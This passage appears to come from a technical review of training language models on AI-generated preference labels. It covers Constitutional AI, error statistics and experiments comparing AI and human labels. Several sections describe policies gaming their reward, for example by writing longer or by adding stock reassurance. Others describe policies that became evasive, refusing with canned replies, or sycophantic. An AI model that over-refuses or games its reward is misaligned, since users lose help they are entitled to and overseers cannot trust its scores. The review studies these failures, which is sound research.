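In Constitutional AI, the preference model's input does not include which of the 16 principles was used to produce a label. Suppose that, for some kind of pair, one principle gives response B a 0.9 probability of being preferred and another gives it 0.4. If the two principles are used equally often, the preference model learns the average probability, 0.65, which corresponds to a gap of 0.62 between the two responses' scores. Averaging the log-odds instead, 2.20 and $-0.41$, would give a gap of 0.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71.

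Averaging probabilities limits how much a very confident verdict can count. If the probability under the first principle is 0.999 instead of 0.9, the fitted gap rises only from 0.62 to 0.84, whereas the mean log-odds would rise to 3.25. With 16 principles, a single principle can move the average label by at most 6.25 percentage points. Suppose one principle is meant as an absolute prohibition and the probability for B under it is 0.999, while under each of the other 15 it is 0.4. The average is 0.44, so the preference model favours A despite the prohibition.

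Averaging also hides conflict between principles. If one principle gives 0.95 and another gives 0.05, the average is 0.5, the same as if neither principle favoured either answer. The score then doesn't push the policy toward either one.

Clamping probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, as Bai and colleagues did for reasoned verdicts, changes 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves 0.4 as it is, so the average is 0.5 and the gap is zero. Since nearly all reasoned verdicts end up at one of the two limits, the labels come close to a majority vote among the principles. A developer who wants one principle to override the others therefore has to sample it more often or write the priority into the wording, so that the feedback model takes the conflict into account before it gives a probability.

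### Random errors and repeated errors

Suppose that each comparison has a right answer and that raters find it 70 percent of the time, independently of one another. A majority of three raters is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 92 percent of the time. A feedback model that is wrong on a fixed 15 percent of comparisons stays 85 percent accurate however often a developer repeats the question. It is more accurate than a majority of five raters (84 percent) but less accurate than a majority of seven (87 percent).

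A preference model pools similar pairs, so it can get the benefit of a majority vote even when only one rater judges each pair. If raters are right 70 percent of the time, the model fits a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the better response. Random errors shrink this gap but do not reverse it, so the model can be right more often than the raters whose judgements it was trained on.

The same pooling can remove some of the feedback model's errors. If the feedback model mislabels 15 percent of pairs with no pattern that the network can learn, those errors also only shrink the gap, and the 85 percent figure understates the preference model's accuracy. Errors that follow a recognisable feature survive. If the feedback model favours longer answers, the preference model learns to favour length, and adding more labels only makes it learn that bias more precisely.

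It is too optimistic to treat human raters' errors as independent. Suppose raters are right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of comparisons, but only 30 percent of the time on the rest, where a confident tone misleads most of them. Their average is still 70 percent, but a majority vote of three is now right only 76 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 81 percent. With very many raters, the figure approaches 80 percent. On these assumptions, the feedback model, at 85 percent, is more accurate than a majority vote of any number of people. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to determine which labeller is better, because it doesn't measure how much of each one's error repeats.

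A feedback model's errors depend partly on how it is asked to judge, so combining different ways of asking removes some errors that repeating the same question would not. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models check their own answers by giving a probability that an answer was correct, by reasoning to a yes or no, and by reasoning to a score from 1 to 10. The methods' verdicts were only weakly correlated. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B's remaining answers by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

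All of this assumes that a right answer exists. When raters want different things, a majority vote discards the minority's preferences even though they aren't mistakes.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A small number of human labels can cancel a feedback model's systematic error. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the second answer in some kind of pair. The feedback model has labelled $N$ pairs, and a further $n$ pairs have both a human label $h_j$ and an AI label $f_j$. The estimate

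$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

takes the AI average and adds the average error on the pairs with both labels. If the feedback model overstates the second answer's share by 10 points, the correction subtracts 10 points, give or take sampling error. Recent statistical methods built on this idea go by the name of prediction-powered inference.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The $n$ pairs must be drawn at random from the same distribution as the other $N$, which may not hold if the policy changed between collecting the two sets. The human labels, including any shared biases, must be the standard the developer cares about. The feedback model must not have been tuned on those labels, because the measured error would then be too small.

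Even when the assumptions hold, AI labels only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed. With unlimited AI labels, scaled by the best constant, the variance of the estimate is $1 - \rho^2$ times the variance from human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI labels. Suppose each label picks one of two answers, each answer wins half the time, and the feedback model agrees with the raters on 75 percent of pairs. Then $\rho = 0.5$, and adding the AI labels is equivalent to having 1.33 times as many human labels. At 90 percent agreement, the multiplier is 2.8. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another far less often than that, so a feedback model probably can't agree with individual raters that often on similar data.

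A developer can also skip the correction and accept the bias. An AI average that is off by 5 percentage points is about as accurate as the average of 100 human labels on evenly split pairs, whose standard error is also 5 points. With fewer than 100 human labels, the AI average is the better estimate, but with thousands it is clearly worse.

The correction is harder to apply when training a preference model. The loss is linear in the label, so a developer can correct it in the same way. But on the pairs with both labels this adds the term $-(h_j - f_j)\Delta_j$, which has no minimum. A large network can memorise those pairs and lower the total loss indefinitely by widening the gaps $\Delta_j$. The correction is therefore safest for averages and for models with few parameters. Constitutional AI did not use such a correction, and no pair in its training data had both a human and an AI label,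 so the feedback model's error could not be measured from that data.

### Why judging may be easier than generating

When a policy learns from its own judgements, the labels add no outside facts. By the data-processing inequality, processing what the model already contains cannot create new information about the world. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) accepts this and argues that the gain is computational. The policy already gives good answers some probability but rarely samples them. If it can recognise a good answer, training can make that answer more likely.

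The argument assumes that judging is easier than generating. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, and computer scientists believe the same holds for a large class of problems. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) uses this asymmetry to explain why a separate preference model helps. The rule for judging is relatively simple, so a model can learn it from few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, so it needs less data than training the policy directly on the comparisons.

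Song and colleagues measured the asymmetry as the generation-verification gap. In their main experiments, a model writes 128 answers to each question and judges every one, and the gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all of them. A positive gap improves the policy only if the answers vary in quality, the judgements correlate with quality, and the training reproduces the filtered answers faithfully.

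The gap is often missing. On school mathematics problems, Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap under nearly any method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, only the largest models gained from filtering. It added 17 points to Qwen-2 72B's 9 percent solve rate, but essentially nothing for the smaller Qwen-2 models. A model may therefore be unable to check answers even when checking is easy in theory. Song and colleagues also varied the judge and the generator separately. The gap grew when the judge was more capable and shrank when the generator was, because a more capable generator's mistakes are harder to spot. This favours using a feedback model larger than the policy, as Lee and colleagues did in most of their experiments.

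On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41 percent correctly. Song and colleagues concluded that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, and that judging adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify this in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that each model learned to recognise a fact before it could produce it. The gap opened after some exposure to the facts and usually closed after more. The tasks also differed. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues' main tests supplied a correct candidate and a wrong one. A model already finds its own wrong answer plausible, which may be why rejecting it is harder.

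Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and continued training. The models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A feedback model that does the same has little basis for choosing between an outdated answer and a current one.

Most preference labels concern style and quality rather than facts or puzzles. Davidson and colleagues put such judgements in a separate "aesthetic" category, where people and language models can often recognise work that they could not produce. This gap between recognising and producing good work is the hardest to measure because aesthetic judgements have no answer key, but it is probably the most relevant to a preference model.

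### Sharpening and its limits

Huang and colleagues call their account sharpening. A policy sharpens when training moves probability towards the answers that it rates highest itself. Their framework allows a model's written verdicts as the rating, but the theorems use a simpler one, the log-probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer. With that reward, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

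$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training raises the probability of the first answer to 0.66 with $\beta = 1$, and to more than 0.99 with $\beta = 0.1$. If the first answer is correct, the policy improves a great deal without learning anything new, but if it is wrong, the same training makes the mistake nearly certain.

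Tomihari and Sato show that, as the exponent increases, the average true quality of the answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true quality and the model's own rating, across the answers the policy currently gives. Quality therefore improves exactly when this covariance is positive. On competition mathematics problems, sampling from the sharpened distribution raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51 to 71 percent. In a control network with random weights, sharpening also raised the network's rating of its own answers, but accuracy stayed at zero. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

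The same algebra works for any score, including a preference model's, with $1/\beta$ in place of the exponent, and it describes overoptimisation. At first the covariance between the score and true quality is positive, so both rise together. As the policy concentrates on high-scoring answers, the remaining differences in score may reflect the preference model's mistakes more than quality. True quality peaks when the covariance reaches zero and falls once it is negative.

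Sharpening also needs a starting model that is reasonably likely to produce good answers. Huang and colleagues measure this by coverage, which is the average across prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting model gives to its top-rated answer. If p is one in a thousand for every prompt, the coverage coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method of this kind needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this dependence for some classes of model. But their guarantees for reinforcement learning also require the best answer to be more likely than any other answer by a fixed margin, and the number of samples needed grows as the margin shrinks.

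In Huang and colleagues' experiments, picking the most likely of up to 50 sampled answers beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, and sometimes the most likely answers were short and skipped necessary reasoning. The experiments did not test written verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence about self-judging with principles.

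Repeating the process relaxes some of these conditions but not the most important one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single round can fail when the starting model spreads its probability too thinly, and that the influence of a poor start fades exponentially over further rounds. But the reward is again the model's own log-probability, and a round fails when the model's most likely answer has a probability of one half or less, a test that a model confident in a wrong answer would pass.

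In an experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), training on self-generated evidence stayed internally coherent, but accuracy on an external test ended at 54 percent, about where it started. A method that searched for the mechanism behind the data and checked candidates with an independent verifier reached 100 percent. The two methods differed in other ways too, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the verifier.

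In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models for self-consistency, but that this objective needs an external one beside it to prevent trivial solutions. For instance, a model that gives every answer the same verdict never contradicts itself. They cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the user. In RLAIF, the frozen feedback model and the KL penalty keep the policy from lowering its own standards during training, but neither corrects a standard that was wrong at the start. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same limit for models that criticise and revise their answers without training. Criticism gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

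A principle can select among the standards a model already contains. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that pretraining gives a model latent values that its ordinary answers do not fully express, and that a constitution brings them out in its judgements. This would explain how a sentence about a wise and ethical person can improve a policy without adding any new facts. It is still a hypothesis, which Young works out in a simplified linear model. In that model, a harmful constitution could bring out bad values in the same way.

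## Experiments that compare AI labels with human labels

Constitutional AI provided the first evidence on whether AI labels can train a policy as well as human labels do. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations in which two models answered each turn, and choose the answer they preferred. The team used 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness to calculate Elo scores for 24 model snapshots of different sizes and stages of training.

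Policies trained using harmlessness labels from a feedback model scored as more harmless than policies trained using human labels, both overall and at any given level of helpfulness. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a label, the policy became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. These results show that the method works, but they are much weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones, because the policies differed in several other ways.

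### What else differed in Constitutional AI

The policies trained on human labels started from a pretrained model, while those trained on AI labels started from a model that had already learned from revised answers and was more helpful and more harmless. All the runs used the same prompts, but this difference gave the policies trained on AI labels a head start. The head start cannot explain the whole result, because crowdworkers rated that starting model as less harmless than the finished policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on the AI labels closed that gap and produced the lead in harmlessness.

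The grading standard is a more serious problem. The evaluators were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the human harmlessness labels came from the earlier project, whose crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. The policy trained with human labels was therefore graded by a different standard from the one it had learned, whereas the team had written the principles for the AI labels with the new standard in mind. The evaluators were also different people from the crowdworkers, and were hired through the labelling company Surge AI instead of Upwork and Mechanical Turk.

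As training went on, the harmlessness Elo of the policy trained with human labels fell, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive. They also used a separate model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successfully a red-teamer had drawn out something harmful. By that measure, averaged over 256 answers to each of 64 prompts, the same policy became steadily less harmful. The measure may be poorly calibrated, but the two results together suggest that the evaluators were penalising evasion rather than harm.

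In a fairer test, people would have used the new instructions to relabel the same pairs of answers that the feedback model judged. Nobody has published that experiment on Anthropic's data.

#### Evasion and harshness

Policies trained on human labels and policies trained on AI labels failed in different ways. Those trained on human labels gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that", and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. Those trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, but too much training made them harsh or led them to add stock reassurance to their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such policy clearly rejected the idea, then spent several sentences assuring the questioner of their own worth.

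These failures have the same cause. In each case, the policy learned a simple kind of response that raised its score on nearly every red-team prompt. A refusal scores well with a rater asked only about harm, and a mixture of disapproval and reassurance scores well under a principle about being ethical and kind.

The contrast between evasiveness under human labels and preachiness under AI labels probably has more to do with the labelling instructions than with who followed them. Bai and colleagues point out that the evasiveness may have come partly from the labelling task, in which crowdworkers picked the more *harmful* answer at each turn. A feedback model given the same task might also have taught the policy to be evasive.

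"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) compared AI labellers with a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, using 438 questions with a known better answer. Of these, 217 were new questions written to be harder than an older set, including some where the better answer is harmless and helpful and the other is evasive. A 52-billion-parameter language model that reasoned before choosing was nearly as accurate as the preference model, and the trend suggested that larger models would catch up. Feedback models have improved a great deal since then.

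### Changing only the source of the labels

Lee and colleagues removed most of these confounds. For each task, they trained two preference models on the same pairs of answers, one with the original human labels and the other with labels from PaLM 2 Large. The pairs came from OpenAI's 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and from two Anthropic datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with over 40,000 training comparisons. Both preference models started from versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The policies trained against them started from the same fine-tuned model and went through the same reinforcement learning.

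Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers to new prompts, with three people rating each item. For harmlessness, they instead judged each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Win rate over the fine-tuned baseline | 73% | 71% |
| | The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
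| Helpful dialogue | Win rate over the fine-tuned baseline | 64% | 63% |
| | The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue | Share of answers rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| | The same, corrected for length | 78% | 91% |

Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

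The length correction matters because people tend to prefer longer answers. Summaries from the two trained policies averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates at equal length. For summaries, the win rate over the baseline falls from 71 to 59 percent with AI labels and from 73 to 61 percent with human labels. Both policies lose more than half of their advantage over an even split, so much of what they learned from reinforcement learning was apparently to write more. The two policies still perform about equally after the correction, with the AI-label policy winning 47 percent of direct comparisons in summaries and 50 percent in dialogue. Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect because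 it assumes that the curve captures the effect of length correctly.

They also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither kind of label meaningfully improved on the baseline after they corrected for length. The finding that the two kinds of label perform equally well therefore applies only to tasks on which the method works.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. With 500 independent comparisons, for instance, the 95 percent confidence interval around an even split extends more than 4 percentage points in each direction, so the experiment could miss a modest advantage for either kind of label. The results rule out a large advantage for human labels on these two tasks with these models.

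#### The result for harmlessness

The only significant difference was in harmlessness, and it favoured the AI labels. Evaluators' dislike of evasion, which made the result in Constitutional AI hard to interpret, cannot explain this difference. A bland refusal should count as harmless when evaluators judge each answer separately, so any habit of evasion that the policy trained on human labels picked up from Anthropic's crowdworkers should have raised its score.

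But the harmless rate does not measure helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score close to 100 percent. The 12-point lead could therefore mean that training on AI labels made the policy better at recognising harm, or only that it made the policy more cautious.

#### Remaining impurities

A language model also had some influence on the policies trained with human labels. To choose the final version of each policy, Lee and colleagues took four high-scoring checkpoints, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their answers with the baseline's, and inspected a dozen examples by hand. If language models have preferences that people do not share, this step would have brought some of those preferences into both the human-label and AI-label policies, making them more alike.

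The researchers also read the summaries. Policies trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the Reddit post never mentioned. Policies trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that the post did not ask. These patterns may not hold in general, because when evaluators ranked 70 examples blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the two kinds of policy was not significant.

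#### Pooling the two kinds of label

Lee and colleagues trained a preference model for summaries on human and AI labels together, which might help if the two have different weaknesses, but they found no improvement over human labels alone. The resulting policy won 71 percent of comparisons with the baseline, while the policy that used only human labels won 74 percent. That difference was not significant, though correcting for length widened the gap, to 61 percent against 67 percent.

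Simply pooling human and AI labels hides disagreements, as averaging over principles does. Disagreements between people and the feedback model could have prompted a closer look at those pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the resulting policy's answers, but they leave both ideas to future work.

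### Better predictions without better policies

Before reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues tested how often each preference model gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen, using comparisons that neither model had trained on. The models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks: 79.3 against 74.2 percent for summaries, 76.0 against 67.8 for helpful dialogue, and 72.1 against 69.7 for harmless dialogue. Yet the policies trained with the human-label models were no better on the first two tasks, and worse on harmless dialogue.

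Part of the gap is probably an artefact of the test. The held-out labels came from the same group of raters as the training labels, so a preference model can raise its accuracy by learning that group's habits. Suppose that 10 percent of the choices depend on a habit unrelated to quality, such as a liking for a certain turn of phrase. A preference model that has learned the habit predicts all of those choices correctly, and one that has not predicts half of them correctly. The resulting 5-point gap in accuracy is about the size of the gap for summaries. But the evaluators who judge the final policies may not share the habit, in which case the extra accuracy would not improve their ratings of the policies.

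The pairs were also unrepresentative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had written the answers in them, but the preference models were used to score answers from a PaLM 2 policy. Both preference models were therefore scoring answers unlike their training data from the first step of reinforcement learning, and their accuracy on the original pairs may not carry over to the policy's answers.

When an AI supplies the labels, too, a preference model's accuracy on held-out human labels is evidently a rough guide to how useful it will be. Lee and colleagues used two different prompts to collect AI labels for summaries. The preference model trained on labels from the simpler prompt predicted human choices better, at 77.9 against 74.2 percent, but evaluators preferred the policy trained with the other preference model 59 percent of the time. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small supplied the labels, the preference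 model reached only 66.4 percent, but its policy beat the baseline 68 percent of the time. After the correction for length, that policy did exactly as well as the one with labels from PaLM 2 Large. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a preference model is to run the reinforcement learning and have people judge the policy.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and the human ones. This definition makes sense if the aim is to reproduce raters' choices. However, it also counts a feedback model as biased if it doesn't share an irrelevant habit of the raters, and the experiments with PaLM 2 suggest that some differences of this kind do no harm.

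### Gains from a stronger feedback model

A model trained on AI labels can also beat the baseline for reasons other than the quality of the labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), observed that open-source developers usually fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then collected preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step may have improved the policy only because it used a stronger model. If so, fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers should work just as well, without any preference labels.

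They tested this with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and with several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. In the first arm, a model learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. In the second, it imitated GPT-3.5 on 10 percent of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90 percent. In the third, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without preference labels. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers.

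After models were trained on GPT-3.5's answers, training them on GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most of them. But training models to imitate GPT-4's answers worked at least as well in every case. When the researchers used GPT-4 for both the initial answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. The test should have favoured preference training, because the model that supplied the preferences also graded the results, with the same prompt.

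Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions. A strong teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student around the 40th. Comparing pairs of the student's own actions improves the student, but the data contain hardly any excellent actions to reinforce, which is the coverage problem from the theory of sharpening. Copying the teacher therefore gives a higher average reward.

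The underlying model also limits how much the labels can help. Llama 7B won 45 percent of comparisons when it learned from preferences over its own answers, and 48 percent when it learned from preferences over Mistral 7B's better answers. Mistral won 71 percent with its own data and 69 percent with Llama's, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of data.

#### How far the objection reaches

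These experiments contain no human labels, so they do not show that AI labels are worse than human ones. Sharma and colleagues used DPO in the main experiments, so they did not train a separate preference model there. They claim only that replacing people with a language model inside the RLHF recipe may be a poor use of the language model, partly because comparing two answers can take more computation than writing one. By contrast, they suggest that RLHF with human labels does improve on imitation because people find detailed answers laborious to write but readily prefer them when they see them.

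Lee and colleagues' experiments, though not written as a reply, answer part of the objection. The baseline model was trained on summaries written by Reddit users. When the feedback model was no larger than the policy, evaluators still preferred the policy's summaries to the baseline's 68 percent of the time. But the Reddit users' summaries are weak examples, since evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to them 79 percent of the time. Training the policy to imitate PaLM 2's own summaries might have worked as well, and the paper does not include that comparison.

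The helpful dialogue experiment gives stronger evidence that a policy can improve without imitating a better model. The feedback model and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, yet the trained policy beat the starting policy 66 percent of the time. However, that experiment used direct scoring. In Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning also made the policy considerably more harmless without any input from a stronger model.

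A stronger feedback model probably accounts for much of the gain in the open-source projects of 2023, but not for all of the gain in every experiment. Experiments on AI labels therefore also need a baseline policy that imitates the feedback model's own answers.

### Sending people the doubtful comparisons

By 2025, researchers had largely moved from choosing between AI and human labels to working out which comparisons still need a person. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label every pair, then a preference model to find the labels that are likely to be wrong.

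The procedure uses the preference model's disagreement with its own training labels to decide which ones to correct. Xu and colleagues train the model on the AI labels, then sort all the pairs by the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. Suppose the feedback model chose answer A over answer B. If A scores 3 points higher than B, the label fits the general pattern and they keep it. If the scores are close, or B is slightly ahead, they send the pair to a person. If B scores 3 points higher, the label contradicts a strong pattern and they reverse it without human review. The actual cut-offs are set where the sorted curve of gaps bends sharply. The researchers then train a new preference model on the corrected labels and repeat the process.

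They report that, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on OpenAI's summaries, the labels became as accurate as a full set of human labels while people judged only 6 to 7 percent of the pairs. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed policies trained on all the human labels. If this result is correct, some labels in the full human set must make the trained policy worse. That is plausible for Anthropic's data, given how often researchers and crowdworkers disagreed.

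The method catches isolated errors, which stand out against similar pairs, but not errors that the feedback model makes consistently. The preference model learns those too, so a pair mislabelled because of the feedback model's bias towards longer responses looks like one of the most reliably labelled in the dataset, and nobody checks it. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues show people a sample of the most confident labels, less than 0.1 percent of the data, and rewrite the instructions if people disagree with many of them. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 comparisons, which is enough to detect a gross misunderstanding but not a mild bias.

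#### Human labels as examples

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgements as examples to guide the feedback models. The researchers gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets. In a first stage of eight rounds, people labelled some pairs under a strict protocol, and several language models labelled others. For each pair, the language models received similar pairs that people had already judged. The researchers then trained a preference model on the AI labels and tested it on the human labels.

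The researchers collected more AI labels where the preference model failed. For each human-labelled pair it got wrong, they looked up the eight most similar unlabelled pairs. They looked up four for a pair it got right with 60 percent confidence, and only one for a pair it got right with 90 percent confidence. In a second stage, preference models from the first stage and other language models filtered tens of millions of pairs with no people involved. Human labels for the final set of 26 million pairs would cost 26 million dollars at one dollar per comparison, the low end of Lambert's estimate.

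An 8-billion-parameter preference model trained this way averaged 79.3 percent across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open preference model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8 percent, and GPT-4o acting as a judge averaged 70.4 percent. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the new model scored 70.6 percent and GPT-4o scored 67.7 percent. Based on further experiments, Liu and colleagues report that the human labels and the human examples used to guide the language models both contributed to the result.

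However, these are all accuracies, and the earlier results with PaLM 2 are a reason to interpret them cautiously. Liu and colleagues themselves show that when preference models improved from about 80 to over 90 percent on the popular benchmark RewardBench, their scores on other benchmarks often did not rise.

Neither project contradicts Lee and colleagues, who found no gain from pooling human and AI labels. Pooling treats a human label the same as an AI label, regardless of which example it belongs to. These later methods direct human effort to examples where the AI labels look doubtful, or use one person's judgement to influence many AI labels.

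Human and AI labels have also become harder to distinguish. Liu and colleagues let their annotators consult search engines and language models, and required them to have a language model run code to check whether it worked. They still call these labels human annotation because a person made the final decision.

### Scientific hypotheses

Summarisation and everyday conversation suit AI labels because language models are trained on a lot of text about what makes a good summary or conversation. The results may differ for tasks that only a small group of experts can judge, using knowledge they rarely write down.

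Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 people, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. They converted the ratings into pairs, each containing an idea a scientist preferred and one the same scientist rated lower, and trained a 14-billion-parameter preference model on them. They used the standard Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin, which required a larger gap between the model's scores for the two ideas when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

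On held-out pairs, the version for biology agreed with the scientists 69 percent of the time on novelty, 62 percent on feasibility and 67 percent on probability. One of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had done very well on general benchmarks, scored 49, 53 and 55 percent, close to chance. A research agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini, which could search the literature, scored 43, 41 and 55 percent. Some scores probably fell below 50 because the language models gave nearly every idea the same fairly high rating, which left many pairs without a clear winner.

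Bao and colleagues estimated from 26,731 conference submissions that one peer reviewer agrees with another's ranking of two papers 61 percent of the time. The trained model exceeds that figure, but the tasks differ. The reviewers judged other people's finished papers, while the scientists in the survey judged ideas derived from their own work and favoured ideas that resembled their own. The preference model could raise its accuracy by learning to favour the same ideas, much as a preference model for summaries can learn its raters' habits.

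The study also compares a trained model with untrained judges, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels' source. A direct comparison would need another preference model trained on the AI judges' verdicts, but that model would have had very little to learn from verdicts this close to chance. The judges were models from 2025, and the study does not show how the strongest current ones would do.

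### Privacy

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) go further in *PrivacyAlign* and train policies for an assistant that reads a user's emails, calendar and notes, then writes a message on the user's behalf. A good message includes what the recipient needs and leaves out what the recipient should not know. Tamber and colleagues argue that people not only detect privacy violations but also partly define them through their expectations. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of messages. Annotators marked whether each message leaked private information or omitted something relevant, chose the better message in each pair and explained why.

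Without training, small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters matched the human verdict on these pairs 43 to 52 percent of the time, with ties allowed as a verdict. Training on the human annotations raised this to between 77 and 83 percent, about the same as the agreement between annotators (78 percent). These trained judges read two messages and write a verdict, so they are not preference models in the strict sense, but they fill the same role. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each of the policy's messages was its average margin over three alternatives.

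The difference carried over to the policies. The policy ended up worse than it started when an untrained model supplied the reward. When judges trained on human annotations supplied it, the share of clean messages, which neither leak nor omit anything, rose from 13–19 percent to 18–26 percent.

Tamber and colleagues got the best results from a third arrangement, in which they left the judge untrained but put human annotations for the same scenario into its prompt. These annotations gave two or three people's opinions of two similar messages, which the judge could use to assess the policy's new messages. The share of clean messages rose to between 27 and 33 percent, whereas the same judge had made the policy worse when it worked without the annotations. The judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so this was a case of self-judging and the gain cannot be attributed to a stronger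 model.

This does not prove that distilling human labels into a judge is a mistake. The trained judges learned from the preferences and the marks for leaks, but not from the marks for omissions or the written explanations. Their policies therefore learned to share less, and left out something relevant in about 60 percent of messages, compared with about 50 percent under the annotated prompts. The evaluation may also have favoured the annotated prompts, because the final graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read human annotations as well.

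Larger models depend less on annotations. The researchers carefully labelled 60 messages themselves and measured agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For leaks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 without any annotations, compared with 0.62 for the majority verdict of the crowd annotators and between 0.33 and 0.44 for three other commercial models. For omissions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.31 and the crowd 0.39. Sixty messages are too few to separate GPT-5.5 from the crowd with any confidence, but the best feedback model of 2026 may already be close to a group of paid annotators, even on a question of social norms.

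## Experiments on how the labels are obtained

A developer who replaces human raters with a feedback model has to choose the model, its prompt, and the pairs of answers it judges. The easiest way to compare the options is label agreement, the share of comparisons in which the feedback model picks the answer that people picked. Measuring it takes a few thousand human labels and no training. Far more experiments have measured agreement than have tested whether higher agreement leads to a better policy.

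### The test on 438 comparisons

Larger language models were more accurate as feedback models, and written reasoning helped them considerably. Bai and colleagues measured this on the 438 questions on which a 52-billion-parameter language model came close to a preference model trained on human labels. They took 221 of the questions from an older set, on which models already scored well over 90 percent, and added harder ones, mostly about subtle harms.

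The test probably favoured the language models slightly, because some of the harder questions penalise evasive answers, which the preference model had most likely learned to reward. The test also has only 438 questions, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85 percent of the time is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

### Size, reasoning and examples

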